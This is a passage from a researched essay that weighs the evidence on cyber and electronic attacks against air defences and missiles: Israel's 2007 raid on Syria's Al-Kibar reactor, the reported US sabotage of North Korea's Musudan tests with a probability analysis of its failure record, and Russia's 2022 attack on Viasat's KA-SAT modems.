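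Syria cleared the site and let inspectors in for one day in June 2008. They found particles of man-made uranium, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Israel acknowledged the raid in March 2018. Inspectors returned in August 2026, after Assad's fall. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the agency then called the building a reactor without qualification. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said that only the fuel had yet to be loaded, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026).

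### How the planes could have got through

The least exotic explanation, low flight, has the best source. The IDF account states that the aircraft "flew low to stay undetected", which makes this a grade 2 claim. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low, distant aircraft. Over flat ground, a radar on a ten-metre mast can detect an aircraft at 10,000 metres from about 425 kilometres away, but one at 50 metres from only about 42. At 900 kilometres an hour, that cuts the radar crew's warning from almost half an hour to less than three minutes. The attacker needs plenty of fuel, crews who can fly this low at night, and a good map of the radars. The Jewish Chronicle (2018) reports that the jets flew at extremely low altitude for most of nearly two hours and climbed only as they approached the reactor.

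The War Zone doubts that low flight alone could have taken eight ordinary fighters across Syria and out over Turkey without either country noticing. This is reasonable, but Turkey reportedly learned of the overflight only from the dropped fuel tanks, and none of the published accounts says Israel hacked Turkish radars. An air defence that isn't expecting an attack may therefore miss aircraft even when its radars haven't been hacked.

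Jamming is the next simplest explanation. A radar detects an aircraft by its echo. Because the radar's signal travels out and back, the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, while the jammer's signal travels only one way and falls with the square. Doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength but the jamming only to a quarter, so a modest transmitter can drown out a powerful radar until the aircraft come close. The attacker has to know the radar's frequencies and have a transmitter in its line of sight. But a screen full of noise warns the radar crew that something is happening.

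A crew that receives a warning may still do nothing if it can't reach its commanders. Fulghum, Wall and Butler (2007), in *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess*, an article in the trade magazine Aviation Week, cited American analysts who said that Israel had used some "brute-force jamming", and that Syria's centralised defences were vulnerable because they depended on dedicated radio links. Makovsky's officials also described "standard electronic scrambling tools". In 2018 Israel National News quoted an unnamed pilot as saying, "We blinded the enemy's screens." All of this evidence is grade 3, but it comes from several groups of people over eleven years, and air forces had already used such methods for decades.

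The best-known explanation is Suter, an American system for attacking enemy networks from the air. Fulghum (2007), in *Why Syria's Air Defenses Failed to Detect Israelis*, a post on Aviation Week's blog, first connected it with the raid. As he described it, the operators locate an enemy antenna precisely and beam data into it. The data can include false targets or misleading messages, and may even let the operators take control of the radars and point them away from approaching aircraft. A second aircraft listens to the enemy's signals to check that the deception is working. The antenna is the way in, and the false data are the payload. The advantage over jamming is that the enemy's screens still look normal, much as the operators' screens did at Natanz.

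Taking control also requires far more of the attacker, who must know exactly what form of signal the enemy's computers will accept as genuine. A radar receiver is designed to process only echoes, so an attacker can feed it false aircraft much more easily than commands. Taking control would probably require a way into the data links between radars and command posts. Within a week of Fulghum's post, the security newsletter OODA Loop raised a related doubt, arguing that an air defence network is usually a mix of different equipment that even a skilled attacker would need a fair amount of time to study in secret.

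Fulghum's sources for the Suter claim were American "aerospace industry and retired military officials". The post does not indicate that they had taken part in the raid or seen intelligence about it, so the claim is a weak grade 3, bordering on grade 4. The November article had better sources. It reported that the United States had monitored Syria's electronic emissions during the raid, and that analysts believed Israel had entered the network both from the air and "through computer-to-computer links". Monitoring emissions would show which radars were transmitting and where jamming occurred. It would not normally reveal an intrusion by cable, so the analysts either had another source for the computer-to-computer intrusion or inferred it.

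The same article quoted Pinchas Buchris, director general of Israel's defence ministry, on network attack technology. He said he had doubted it five years before, and added, "But we did it." His statement is grade 2 evidence that Israel had such a capability, but he was not talking about Syria.

The November article is also the first source for the claim that Israel bombed a radar. The analysts said the raid began with an attack on a single radar site at Tall al-Abyad, near the Turkish border, apparently with both electronic attack and precision bombs. Destroying a radar opens a gap in coverage if no neighbouring radar covers the same area and the aircraft get through before anyone investigates. This is grade 3, and parts of it are odd. Assad himself had named Tall al-Abyad as the place Israel struck, so either something did happen there or the American account repeated a Syrian cover story.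 Bombing a second site would also have been hard to reconcile with the air force commander's written order that night to keep to as "low signature" as possible.

According to the analysts, "the entire Syrian radar system went off the air" almost immediately afterwards. If that is right, it fits poorly with the Suter account, because a radar that falsely shows its crew an empty sky is still transmitting. A whole network falling silent looks more like a crash, or crews switching off their sets for fear of missiles that home in on radar signals. The analysts did not think that Israel had cut the electricity.

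The last technical explanation is a hidden switch. Someone would have built a secret function into a microprocessor that ended up inside a Syrian radar, and on the night of the strike Israel would have sent a code that shut the radar down. This is access through a supplier, with the payload already in place. It would require tampering at the design stage or in the factory, years before anyone knew there would be a reactor to bomb, and some confidence that the chips would reach the right radars. The code would also need a path to the chip, presumably through the radar's own receiver. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, is the earliest traceable source in print, and it attributes the idea to speculation by bloggers. This explanation is grade 4.

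Syria's own secrecy may explain as much as any of these. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* describes how the general in charge of the project sent its messages on paper by motorcycle courier and kept the work secret even from senior officers. Oleson's *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (2019), a history for an association of former American intelligence officers, notes that Syria had disguised the building as an old fort and had no anti-aircraft missiles near it. An Israeli official told Aviation Week that the Syrian military had not been briefed and its air defences were unprepared (quoted in Israel Matzav's *High tech and low tech in Syria*, 2007). A radar operator who did notice something would have had no reason to think it was heading for anything important.

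These explanations can all be partly true, except perhaps the hidden switch, which no evidence supports. Low flight, some jamming and an undefended target would explain everything outsiders know about the raid. A network attack could also have happened, but the raid's outcome is not evidence for one.

### How the Suter story hardened

Fulghum had been fairly careful, writing that Israel had used "a technology like" Suter and acknowledging that nobody knew which air defence systems were guarding the site. The next day the technology site The Register published *Israel suspected of 'hacking' Syrian air defences* (Leyden, 2007). A day later the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published *Iran Worried Over Syrian Air Defense Failure* (Melman, 2007), which presented the same Aviation Week story as one about jamming. On 8 October ABC News published *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against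 Syrian mystery target* (2007), a reprint from Aviation Week. Its headline presented the electronic attack as fact, although according to the text the mixture of techniques "is not known".

By March 2008 the trade site Airforce Technology was reporting that the raid had used techniques from Suter and a related American programme, whereas earlier reporting had referred only to "a technology like" Suter. Much further down, the article said that Israel might have got into Syria's command system by other means, including ordinary hacking. It also repeated several of Aviation Week's anonymous quotations, so it was largely a repeat of that magazine's reporting, though it looked like a second source.

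The story then entered reference works. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, included it in a guide to international cyber law. The entry, *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, states without qualification that the attack near the border "temporarily disrupted the entire Syrian radar system". For the network attack, its footnotes cite Aviation Week's reporters and Airforce Technology. A lawyer who checked them would find several publications in agreement, and would need to read them closely to notice that they rely on the same few unnamed sources.

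The claim about a hidden switch gained authority in a similar way, though the evidence for it was even weaker. Adee had also reported an anonymous American contractor's claim that a European firm had built a remote kill switch into its chips, which French companies had used in military equipment. IEEE Spectrum could not confirm this claim, which was not about Syria. *Not the First Cyberweapon* (Markoff, 2010), a New York Times article, credited "a European industry source" in IEEE Spectrum with the suggestion that Israel had used such a switch on Syria's radar. Markoff dated that report to a December, so he may have had a later article in mind, but his account reads like a blend of the two claims. Pacific Standard's *Building Backdoors Into Computer Chips* attributed the speculation to IEEE Spectrum itself and did not mention the bloggers.

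### What Israel disclosed, and what it kept back

In March 2018, Israel confirmed that it had carried out the raid. It named the squadrons and released the times, the commander's order and video of the bombs hitting the building. According to Melman (2018), in *Outside the Box*, the military censor gave way only because Israeli journalists had taken the case to the Supreme Court. The Aviationist's *Israeli Combat Aircraft Which Participated In The Attack On The Syrian Nuclear* (2018) reports that the air force also confirmed that an electronic intelligence aircraft, which listens to enemy signals, took part. Israel National News, reporting what the censor had cleared, described an electronic warfare aircraft that disrupted the Syrian defences with Israeli-made equipment.

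The Aviationist noticed that the official release did not mention Suter. The IDF's account does not mention jamming or hacking, and Israel did not officially confirm the break-in in Vienna either. The silence about jamming and hacking is only weak evidence against either, because Israeli aircraft were still striking targets in Syria in 2018, and a government that had found a way into Syria's radar network would have had good reason to keep it secret. The disclosures therefore raised the evidence for low flight to grade 2, gave some further support to jamming, and left the evidence for a network attack as it had been in 2007.

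Syria still had its air defences after the raid, and they hit Israeli aircraft in February 2018, a month before the disclosures. Bombs destroyed the reactor, and any electronic or cyber attack only helped the bombers reach it. Blinding air defences in this way, which American forces have since attempted over Venezuela and Iran, protects the attacker's aircraft but leaves the enemy able to retaliate by other means.

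Amos Yadlin, the head of Israeli military intelligence at the time, told Defense News that he had worried that Syria "could have launched 100 missiles at us the following morning", not that the attack would fail. Israel had no way to disable those missiles, so it prepared for a war and tried to give Assad a reason not to start one. Psychologists who had profiled him for years advised that he might not respond if Israel never publicly claimed the raid, since he could then deny that there had been a reactor. Israel kept quiet for more than ten years, and Syria never retaliated.

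## North Korea's missile failures, 2014 to 2017

From 2014 the United States reportedly tried to make North Korea's missiles fail in the first seconds of their test flights. Many North Korean missiles did fail in those years, but nobody has published an examination of the wreckage or of any malware. The case for sabotage depends on statements by anonymous officials and on the failure rate of one missile, the Musudan.

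### The reported campaign

David Sanger and William Broad first reported in the New York Times in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up its cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile programme, after concluding that ordinary missile defence was failing. The article also ran in The Irish Times as *America's secret 'cyberwar' against North Korean missiles*. The interceptors in Alaska and California, which try to hit an incoming warhead in flight, had missed in 56 percent of their tests, even though conditions were near-perfect.

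North Korean missiles soon began to explode, veer off course and break up in the air. Sanger and Broad accepted that accidents had destroyed some of them, but wrote that "by most accounts" the American programme had made the failures worse. Their evidence was statistical, above all the Musudan's 88 percent failure rate. They did not explain how the sabotage worked, because they had agreed to withhold details that might help North Korea defeat it.

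They also reported that the Bush administration's earlier effort to infiltrate North Korea's missile supply chain was meant to put defects in the parts, as the United States had done to Iran for years. This kind of sabotage doesn't require software, since a valve made of steel that is slightly off specification can pass inspection and then crack under pressure.

Sanger and Broad found that the United States still could not effectively counter North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, which were far more resilient than many experts had thought. The newspaper's later reports were more cautious about the sabotage. An April follow-up, which also ran as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, reported that even people inside Cyber Command and the NSA found it nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused any particular failure. A November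 article, which ran as the Anchorage Daily News' *U.S. experiments with new ways to down North Korean missiles* (2017), described the operation as having had "mixed results". It was never clear how many failures came from cyber attacks, how many from sabotaged parts and how many from North Korea's own manufacturing errors.

Bob Woodward reached a similar conclusion in his book *Fear*. O'Donnell writes in *U.S. anti-missile cyber defense could be less effective than claimed* that Woodward reported attacks on the missiles' "command, control, telemetry and guidance systems" before and during test launches, and called the attacks' success rate "mixed". This may not be independent confirmation, since Woodward could have spoken to some of the same officials.

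No official has confirmed the campaign on the record. Sanger recalled in The New York Times' *A Eureka Moment for Two Times Reporters* that he and Broad asked the government for comment and received none. President Trump told a television interviewer that he would rather not discuss the subject, and that "perhaps they're just not very good missiles". Secretary of State Rex Tillerson came closest to an admission when a Russian reporter asked him how the United States could complain about election interference after its own cyber attacks on Iran and North Korea. He answered that disrupting weapons programmes was a different use of cyber tools.

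### A public doctrine

The Pentagon was much more open about wanting to stop missiles left of launch. General Dempsey's policy paper never mentioned North Korea, but an accompanying map showed a North Korean missile heading for the United States. *Is The Pentagon Really Sabotaging North Korea's Missile Tests With Cyber Attacks?* (Keller, 2017) collected other public signs of this interest. In 2014 the heads of the Army and the Navy urged the defence secretary to adopt left-of-launch and other "non-kinetic" methods. A later budget request credited a programme called Nimble Fire with expanding the Pentagon's potential for electronic attack and offensive cyber operations. On 13 April 2016, two days before the first Musudan launch, the head of the Missile Defense Agency told the Senate that such methods could be "game-changing".

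The Department of Defense set out its formal policy in the 2017 report to Congress. According to that report, the United States has to prepare against an imminent missile attack "well before that threat materializes", and some preparation, such as gathering intelligence, might not count as a use of force. The report does not mention malware, but Vipin Narang, a nuclear strategist at MIT, told The Daily Beast in *Pentagon Push to Hack Nuke Missiles Before They Launch* that the policy would certainly cover cyber attacks on a missile's guidance and efforts to corrupt its supply chain. The censors left in a list of abbreviations from the secret annex, and one entry is a "Special Program for Missile Defeat".

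The policy is therefore grade 2 evidence that the Pentagon wanted this capability and was preparing to use it. It makes the reported campaign more believable, but it does not help establish whether the campaign brought down any missiles.

### The Musudan's record

The Musudan descends from the R-27, a missile that Soviet submarines carried from the 1960s. North Korea's version was launched from a truck, so it was easy to hide, and by most estimates it could reach the American base on Guam. It appeared in a parade in 2010, but North Korea did not fly one until 2016. CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists eight launches that year:

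| Date in 2016 | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 April | Failed at launch |
| 27 April | Failed at launch |
| 28 April | Failed at launch |
| 30 May | Exploded shortly after launch |
| 21 June, first missile | Broke up after about 150 km |
| 21 June, second missile | Flew 400 km and climbed above 1,000 km |
| 9 October | Failed at launch; possibly a different missile |
| 19 October | Failed at launch; possibly a different missile |

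Seven failures in eight launches is a failure rate of 87.5 percent, which the New York Times rounded up to 88. The American military and most analysts thought the two October launches were Musudans, but some suspected they were KN-08s, an intercontinental missile still in development. Excluding those two launches, the Musudan failed five times in six.

The November 2017 article reported that the Musudan's failure rate had "soared" to 88 percent, but there was no earlier rate to compare it with, because North Korea had not flown a Musudan before Obama's order. At Natanz, by contrast, inspectors had counted the centrifuges before, during and after the attack.

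North Korea's missiles as a whole failed much less often than the Musudan. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, concluded in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* (Foreign Policy, 2017) that the missiles were failing because North Korea was developing so many new ones. Using a colleague's database, he counted 66 launches since the start of 2014, of which 51 had succeeded, a failure rate of 23 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korean Missile Test Activity* (2023) gives approximately the same rate for 1994 to 2011. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting launches, but there is no sign of a general rise in failures after Obama's order.

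Twelve of the fifteen failures involved four new designs: five Musudans, three submarine-launched missiles, two anti-ship missiles and two unidentified intercontinental missiles. Lewis seems to have classified the October launches as the unidentified intercontinental missile. The older Scuds and Nodongs, which North Korea would use against South Korea and Japan, worked well.

Ordinary development trouble would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the United States had sabotaged only the missiles that worried it most, since those were the new ones. Lewis's count is strong evidence against a general ability to bring down North Korean missiles, but much weaker evidence against a narrow campaign. He also argued that North Korea and Iran cooperate so closely on missiles that nobody could hack one country's without hacking the other's, and Iran's were not crashing. That would hold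 for a flaw in a shared design, but a bad batch of parts delivered to a North Korean factory could easily have stayed in North Korea.

### Whether there was anything to hack

Two days after the story appeared, the aerospace engineer Markus Schiller and Peter Hayes, the director of the Nautilus Institute, published a technical rebuttal, *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?* (2017). It concentrated on the guidance system, which measures how the missile is moving and steers it back on course. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket does this with Linux-based software. An attacker might corrupt that software, but would first need to know exactly how it worked and then find a way to plant code in it undetected.

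A Scud has no such software. Its guidance system is mechanical and close in design to that of the German V-2 of the Second World War, and Schiller and Hayes compared hacking it to hacking an old jukebox. They believed the Nodong and North Korea's satellite launcher used similar systems. If the Musudan kept the R-27's original guidance system, it too used mechanical technology from the 1960s.

They were less sure about the Musudan, because North Korea might have fitted it with a modern computer. Even then, they thought access was very unlikely, because missiles don't have wireless connections or USB ports. North Korea bought many of its sensors and computers abroad, but American agents would have had to identify the right ones on the black market. The press had also covered Stuxnet for years, so North Korea had plenty of warning.

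*How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, came to a similar view of the missile itself. The missile's only outside connection is a cable to the launch control centre, which is cut when the launch begins. Its engines probably have hardwired controllers with no program to change.

These are good arguments against malware in the guidance computer. Sanger and Broad had reported something broader, though, and several other routes remain open.

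- **Parts.** John Schilling, a rocket specialist who writes for 38 North, thought the parts and supplies that North Korea imported were an easier target than the missiles. Schiller and Hayes's own point about foreign components helps here. The saboteur need not intercept a shipment if he can pose as the supplier, as Langner suspects someone did with Iran.
- **Factories.** North Korea boasts about its computer-controlled milling machines. Malware could make them cut parts to slightly wrong dimensions, or change the temperature of a furnace so that a part looks perfect and breaks under load. Lewis, for all his scepticism, suspected that the United States was very interested in these machines.
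- **Test computers.** Engineers use ordinary computers to plan trajectories and interpret measurements from a flight. An attacker who falsified the results could lead them to approve a bad design, much as fast16 falsified simulations of explosives.
- **Launch equipment.** Computers on the ground may prepare and fire a missile that contains no software. The United States reportedly attacked Iranian launch computers in 2019.
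- **Radio links.** A missile that navigates by its own sensors does not need a radio signal to stay on course, so jamming would not divert it. But a test missile normally sends measurements home by radio, and jamming could deprive the engineers of them.

In theory, a radio attack could also trigger a missile's self-destruct mechanism. According to CSIS, North Korea claimed that its crew deliberately destroyed the first missile of 21 June in mid-flight. If so, the missile had some means of destroying itself, perhaps on a radio command that an attacker could imitate. No evidence suggests that anyone did this, and North Korea had an obvious reason to describe a failure as deliberate.

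The way the missiles failed is a problem for some of these explanations. Most of the Musudans were lost at launch or soon after. According to 38 North, software probably doesn't control the parts of a missile that can explode, and a saboteur would prefer the missile to fail far out at sea, because an explosion in front of the engineers leaves them the wreckage and film to study. But Sanger and Broad's sources described an effort to spoil launches in their "opening seconds". Either the sources were describing a method that outside engineers had not thought of, or that effort did not cause these explosions.

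Sabotage in a factory would probably show up first in ground tests, which outsiders rarely see. North Korea displayed a model of the KN-08 in 2012 but had no successful ground test of it until 2016. 38 North noted that a cyber attack would produce this pattern, but that the delay might have had another cause. If the campaign did succeed, counts of failed launches may miss its most successful operations.

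### Ordinary reasons for the explosions

The Musudan had enough flaws to fail without sabotage. 38 North's *North Korea's Musudan Missile* (2016) used computer simulations to compare it with the R-27, the Soviet missile it was based on. North Korea had lengthened the design to hold more fuel, which made it less stable. A rocket is easier to keep straight if the air pushes on it behind its balance point, as it does on an arrow's feathers. Lengthening the missile moved that push forward by more than it moved the balance point.

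The Musudan was also carried on a truck, where it had to survive rougher handling than the R-27, which Soviet crews had kept in a controlled launch tube. The simulations indicated that the design had very little margin for error and that the one successful missile had probably carried almost no payload.

That missile also had eight fins around its base, which neither the R-27 nor the earlier parade models had. 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016) suggests the fins might explain the improvement. If so, the earlier failures were at least partly due to the design. But the other missile launched that day broke up, as did whatever type of missile North Korea fired in October.

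North Korea was also in a hurry. It conducted three launches in two weeks in April, and the Los Angeles Times' *Apparent North Korea missile success follows flurry of flops* (2016) reported that analysts found it strange to repeat a failed test with no more than a month to look for the cause. In the past North Korea had usually waited a year or so, according to 38 North's *Musudan Could Be Operational Sooner Than Expected* (2016).

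### How much the failure rate proves

Seven failures in eight sounds like too many to be bad luck. Whether it is depends on how often such a missile would fail without any sabotage. If each launch fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least seven failures in eight is

8*p*⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*⁸.

If sabotage raised the failure rate to 87.5 percent, the probability of a record this bad would be about 74 percent. The table compares this with the probability at several normal failure rates. The last column repeats the comparison without the October launches, for five or more failures in six.

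| Normal failure rate | Chance of 7 or more failures in 8 | How many times likelier with sabotage | The same, without October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.0004% | 165,000 | 4,200 |
| 50% | 3.5% | 21 | 7.6 |
| 60% | 11% | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 71% | 28% | 2.6 | 1.8 |

How strongly the eight launches point to sabotage depends on which normal failure rate one takes from the table. At a normal rate of 13 percent, someone who had put the chance of effective sabotage at one in five before looking at the launches would become practically certain of it. If the normal rate were 50 percent, that person would put the probability of sabotage at 84 percent. The probability would be 63 percent at a normal rate of 60 percent, and 39 percent at a normal rate of 71 percent.

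The Musudan's 88 percent failure rate is not comparable to the Soviet R-27's 13 percent, although Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* sets them side by side. The R-27's rate covers about 500 launches over the missile's life, according to StrategyPage's *How North Korea Got It Done* (2016). Most of those launches came after Soviet engineers had got the missile to work, whereas the Musudan's rate comes from the first eight launches of a modified copy built in another country.

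The Star-Advertiser's version of the April article gave another low baseline, a failure rate of 5 to 10 percent for developmental test flights. It acknowledged that countries usually have high failure rates when they start a rocket programme, but argued that North Korea was different because it had made reliable missiles for decades and then got worse. But those reliable missiles were mostly Scuds and related designs. The Musudan had a different engine and more energetic fuel, so North Korea was starting again in most of the ways that matter.

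The sceptics compared it instead with early American rockets. The first Atlas intercontinental missile tumbled and exploded, and four of the next six flights also failed, which gives the 71 percent in the table. Lewis wrote that nine of the first ten launches of the Redstone, later nicknamed "Old Reliable", had failed. These are better comparisons than a mature Soviet missile, but the sceptics picked them because they were famous disasters. A fair baseline would use the first eight flights of every comparable new missile, and neither side produced one. North Korea's own failure rate was roughly 50 percent in its first decade of testing, which ended in 1994.

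A normal failure rate between 50 and 70 percent seems reasonable for the Musudan. Its test record would then be 3 to 21 times as likely with sabotage as without it, which is real but not overwhelming evidence of sabotage. Three further problems weaken that evidence.

First, the launches were not independent. If engineers launch again two weeks after a failure, the second missile may well have the same fault, in which case the two explosions provide little more evidence than one. This objection has limits, because 38 North pointed out in October 2016 that North Korea was not simply repeating old failures.

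Assuming a failure rate of 87.5 percent under sabotage also favors the sabotage theory, because that figure comes from the record the theory is supposed to explain. If sabotage had instead raised the failure rate from 60 to 75 percent, the probability of seven or more failures would be 37 percent, only about 3.5 times the probability without sabotage.

Finally, the reporters singled out the Musudan after it had failed. Sanger recalled that the investigation began when he and Broad noticed how many launches were failing. Lewis listed four new missiles with several failures each. If four missiles each flew eight times and normally failed 60 percent of the time, the chance that at least one would do as badly as the Musudan would be 36 percent.

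So we can't conclude from the failure rate that the sabotage worked. At most, the rate makes an already plausible story somewhat more plausible. Better evidence comes from the officials who told Sanger and Broad that the programme had helped. They may have been right, but several of them presumably had budgets or reputations that depended on the programme.

### After the Musudan

In the autumn of 2016, months before the New York Times published its story, Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was interfering with the launches. Such an investigation can slow a programme even if there are no spies to find. William Perry, a former defence secretary, thought that disrupting tests would be "a pretty effective way" of stopping an intercontinental missile.

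Cyber and electronic attack did not stop North Korea from launching intercontinental missiles. According to the Anchorage Daily News' version of the November article, Kim ordered a change of design, after which the test launches were far more successful. The long-range missiles that North Korea flew in 2017 used a different liquid-fuelled engine from the Musudan's. North Korea launched two intercontinental missiles that July and a third on 28 November, which the Pentagon confirmed the same day, as Epatko (2017) reported in *Could the U.S. actually shoot down a North Korean missile?*.

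The improvement fits both explanations of the earlier failures. A new engine would have removed a flaw in the old one. It would also have brought in new parts and perhaps new suppliers, so an attack tailored to the Musudan might no longer have worked.

Advocates of the sabotage had told Sanger and Broad that it had delayed a North Korean threat to American cities by several years. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile about three and a half years after Obama's order and fifteen months after the first Musudan explosion. It might have been faster without interference, but those dates make it unlikely that the Musudan's failures caused a delay of several years. An unseen delay in the ground tests of other missiles is harder to rule out.

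The Trump administration responded to the 2017 tests by asking Congress for an extra $4 billion, including hundreds of millions for "disruption/defeat" efforts. Several officials confirmed that these included another, more sophisticated attempt at cyber and electronic strikes. Michael Sulmeyer, who had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon, warned that "it can be hard to achieve the effects we want, when we want them". *Countering missile threats 'left of launch'* (Werner, 2026) reports that American agencies were still working with companies on such tools in April 2026.

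North Korea has meanwhile built a large and varied arsenal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's January 2026 fact sheet counts more than 300 launches since 1984 and puts the failure rate from 2011 to 2023 at about 15 percent, even with the Musudans included. Between 2022 and 2024, North Korea flight-tested three more types of intercontinental missile, two of which use solid fuel and so need no fuelling before launch. It revealed another, the Hwasong-20, in 2025.

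In early October 2026, North Korea fired a new intermediate-range missile. Panda (2026) considers it the country's most significant new strategic weapon since the Hwasong-20 in *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*. About a week later, North Korea launched several ballistic missiles from the Pyongyang area, at least one of which flew more than 900 kilometres, according to *N. Korea fires multiple ballistic missiles after SK's hypersonic weapon test* (The Korea Times, 2026).

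A successful launch does not show that a missile can deliver a warhead. Sankaran and Fetter (2020) pointed out that North Korea had flown intercontinental missiles only on steep paths that come down nearby, never on a normal one, and that there was little evidence it had tested a realistic re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. The flights between 2022 and 2024 were also steep. Any remaining doubts about the arsenal now concern the end of the flight much more than the first seconds.

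### Spoiling a test and stopping a salvo

Even if the sabotage had worked as well as its advocates hoped and had caused most of the Musudan failures, the United States would still have been far from able to stop a North Korean attack.

A missile test is easy for an attacker to prepare for. North Korea chooses the date, but it is sometimes predictable. For example, North Korea first launched a Musudan on the birthday of the country's founder, Kim Il Sung. A test usually involves only one or two missiles, and an attacker who fails to stop one can try again at the next test.

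In a war, North Korea would choose when to launch and would give no warning. It moves its missiles around the country on trucks and can fire them from many places. It has also practised firing several at once, and launched four together in March 2017, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Physics Today's *Media examine missile defense from SDI to THAAD*. An attacker would have only one chance to reach all of the missiles, including those stored in tunnels for months.

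A high failure rate also gives much less protection against a salvo than against a single missile. If every missile had the Musudan's failure rate of 87.5 percent and failed independently, there would still be a 41 percent chance that at least one missile in a salvo of four worked. In a salvo of twenty, the chance would be 93 percent. To bring the chance for a salvo of twenty below 1 percent, each missile would have to fail about 99.95 percent of the time.

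Missile failures would not be independent if the missiles had a *common flaw*, a weakness shared by many weapons, because one attack could then disable them all together. A defective part in every guidance system might be such a flaw. But it would have to stay hidden through years of testing and then appear in wartime, whereas the reported campaign tried to make missiles fail in tests. When a missile keeps exploding in tests, its owner investigates and then redesigns it or stops relying on it, as North Korea did. 38 North considered a subtler attack, in which false test results persuade engineers that a crippled missile works, and judged that the deception could not last once North Korea began realistic operational tests.

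North Korea also wouldn't need its newest missiles to do terrible damage. The Scuds and Nodongs aimed at South Korea and Japan have a long record of working, and Schiller and Hayes thought nobody could hack their mechanical guidance. Lewis and Unal warned that an enemy that feared losing its missiles might fire them sooner.

The Department of Defense's wartime plan reflects these limits. The 2017 report lists four kinds of operation that commanders should combine to stop missiles before launch: attacks on the missiles and their supporting systems, suppression of air defences, fighter escorts and fighter sweeps. The first kind includes both bombing and non-kinetic attacks. Even all four together do not guarantee that a commander will stop every missile, according to the report.

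## Russia's opening attack on Ukraine, 2022

Russia combined several of these methods when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its hackers cut off a satellite internet service, its jammers and decoys confused Ukrainian radars, and its missiles and aircraft attacked more than 100 air-defence sites, bases and stores in three days. Ukraine was weaker than Russia, but it had about 60 anti-aircraft missile batteries and eight years' experience of fighting Russian forces. No other public case comes as close to a major power trying to disable a large, prepared military at the start of a war. Ukraine's air defences barely worked as a system for about a day, but within about a week they had recovered enough to force Russian jets to fly at 500 feet or lower.

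Most of what outsiders know about the air defences comes from two studies for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, drew on data from Ukraine's General Staff, much of it still secret. Zabrodskyi, a Ukrainian general, took part in the wartime decisions, and he and his co-authors ask readers to treat their account as testimony. Bronk, Reynolds and Watling (2022), in *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence*, examined captured Russian weapons and interviewed Ukrainian officers but no Russians. Their figures are grade 2, because named people vouch for them but outsiders cannot check the data.

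### The attack on the satellite modems

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to homes and businesses in Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat had bought it in 2021, but the Italian company Skylogic still ran the network on the ground. Its customers included Ukrainian military and police units, according to government contracts reviewed by Reuters (*Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine*, Gulf Today, 2022).

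The attackers disabled modems on the ground without touching the satellite. On the evening before the invasion, someone tried to log in to the remote connection that administrators used to reach the network's control servers in northern Italy. The first attempts failed, but hours later the attacker found a credential that worked, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, which reported on a 2023 talk by Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security. That login gave the attackers the access they needed to deliver the payload, which Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes as legitimate management commands sent to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in each modem's flash memory, and a modem without that data could not join the network.

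Viasat first detected malicious traffic from modems inside Ukraine at 5:02 a.m. Ukrainian time. At 6:15 modems across Europe began to drop off the network in large numbers, and this continued for about 45 minutes. The British government said the attack began about an hour before the invasion, so most of the modems probably failed just as the invasion began.

The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems, between a third and two-fifths of those on the network. It disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine, but this affected only several thousand customers there. It also affected tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe and cut operators' remote connection to 5,800 German wind turbines. The modems shared a flaw in that anyone who controlled the management network could send commands to all of them.

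The attackers also tried to prevent a recovery. They flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes so that disconnected modems could not reconnect. When Viasat blocked the flood, the attackers began keeping particular terminals offline, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. Colaluca thought the attackers "had specific targets in mind" but would not say where those terminals were.

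Accounts conflict on how badly the modems were damaged. Rob Joyce of the NSA said that they "had to go back to the factory", and the British government quoted Viasat as saying that tens of thousands of them could not be repaired. But Viasat wrote in its own report that a factory reset would fully restore them, and that it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March because that was often quicker. Viasat had examined the modems, so its account is more reliable, but whether they could be repaired would have mattered little to a Ukrainian unit that needed a link that morning.

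It is also unclear how much preparation the attack took. In 2022 Viasat blamed a misconfigured remote-access device, but in 2023 Colaluca said that the company still did not know how the attackers had first got into the device, and that it had considered whether an insider was involved. He thought parts of the attack showed a deep understanding of the network, while others just used tools already on it. CyberScoop reported that the political scientist Thomas Rid considered the attack "significantly less sophisticated than expected". The attackers may have studied the network for months, but once they had logged in they needed only one night. Stuxnet's makers needed years, largely because they had to understand a unique plant, whereas the Viasat attackers could use one set of commands on thousands of modems.

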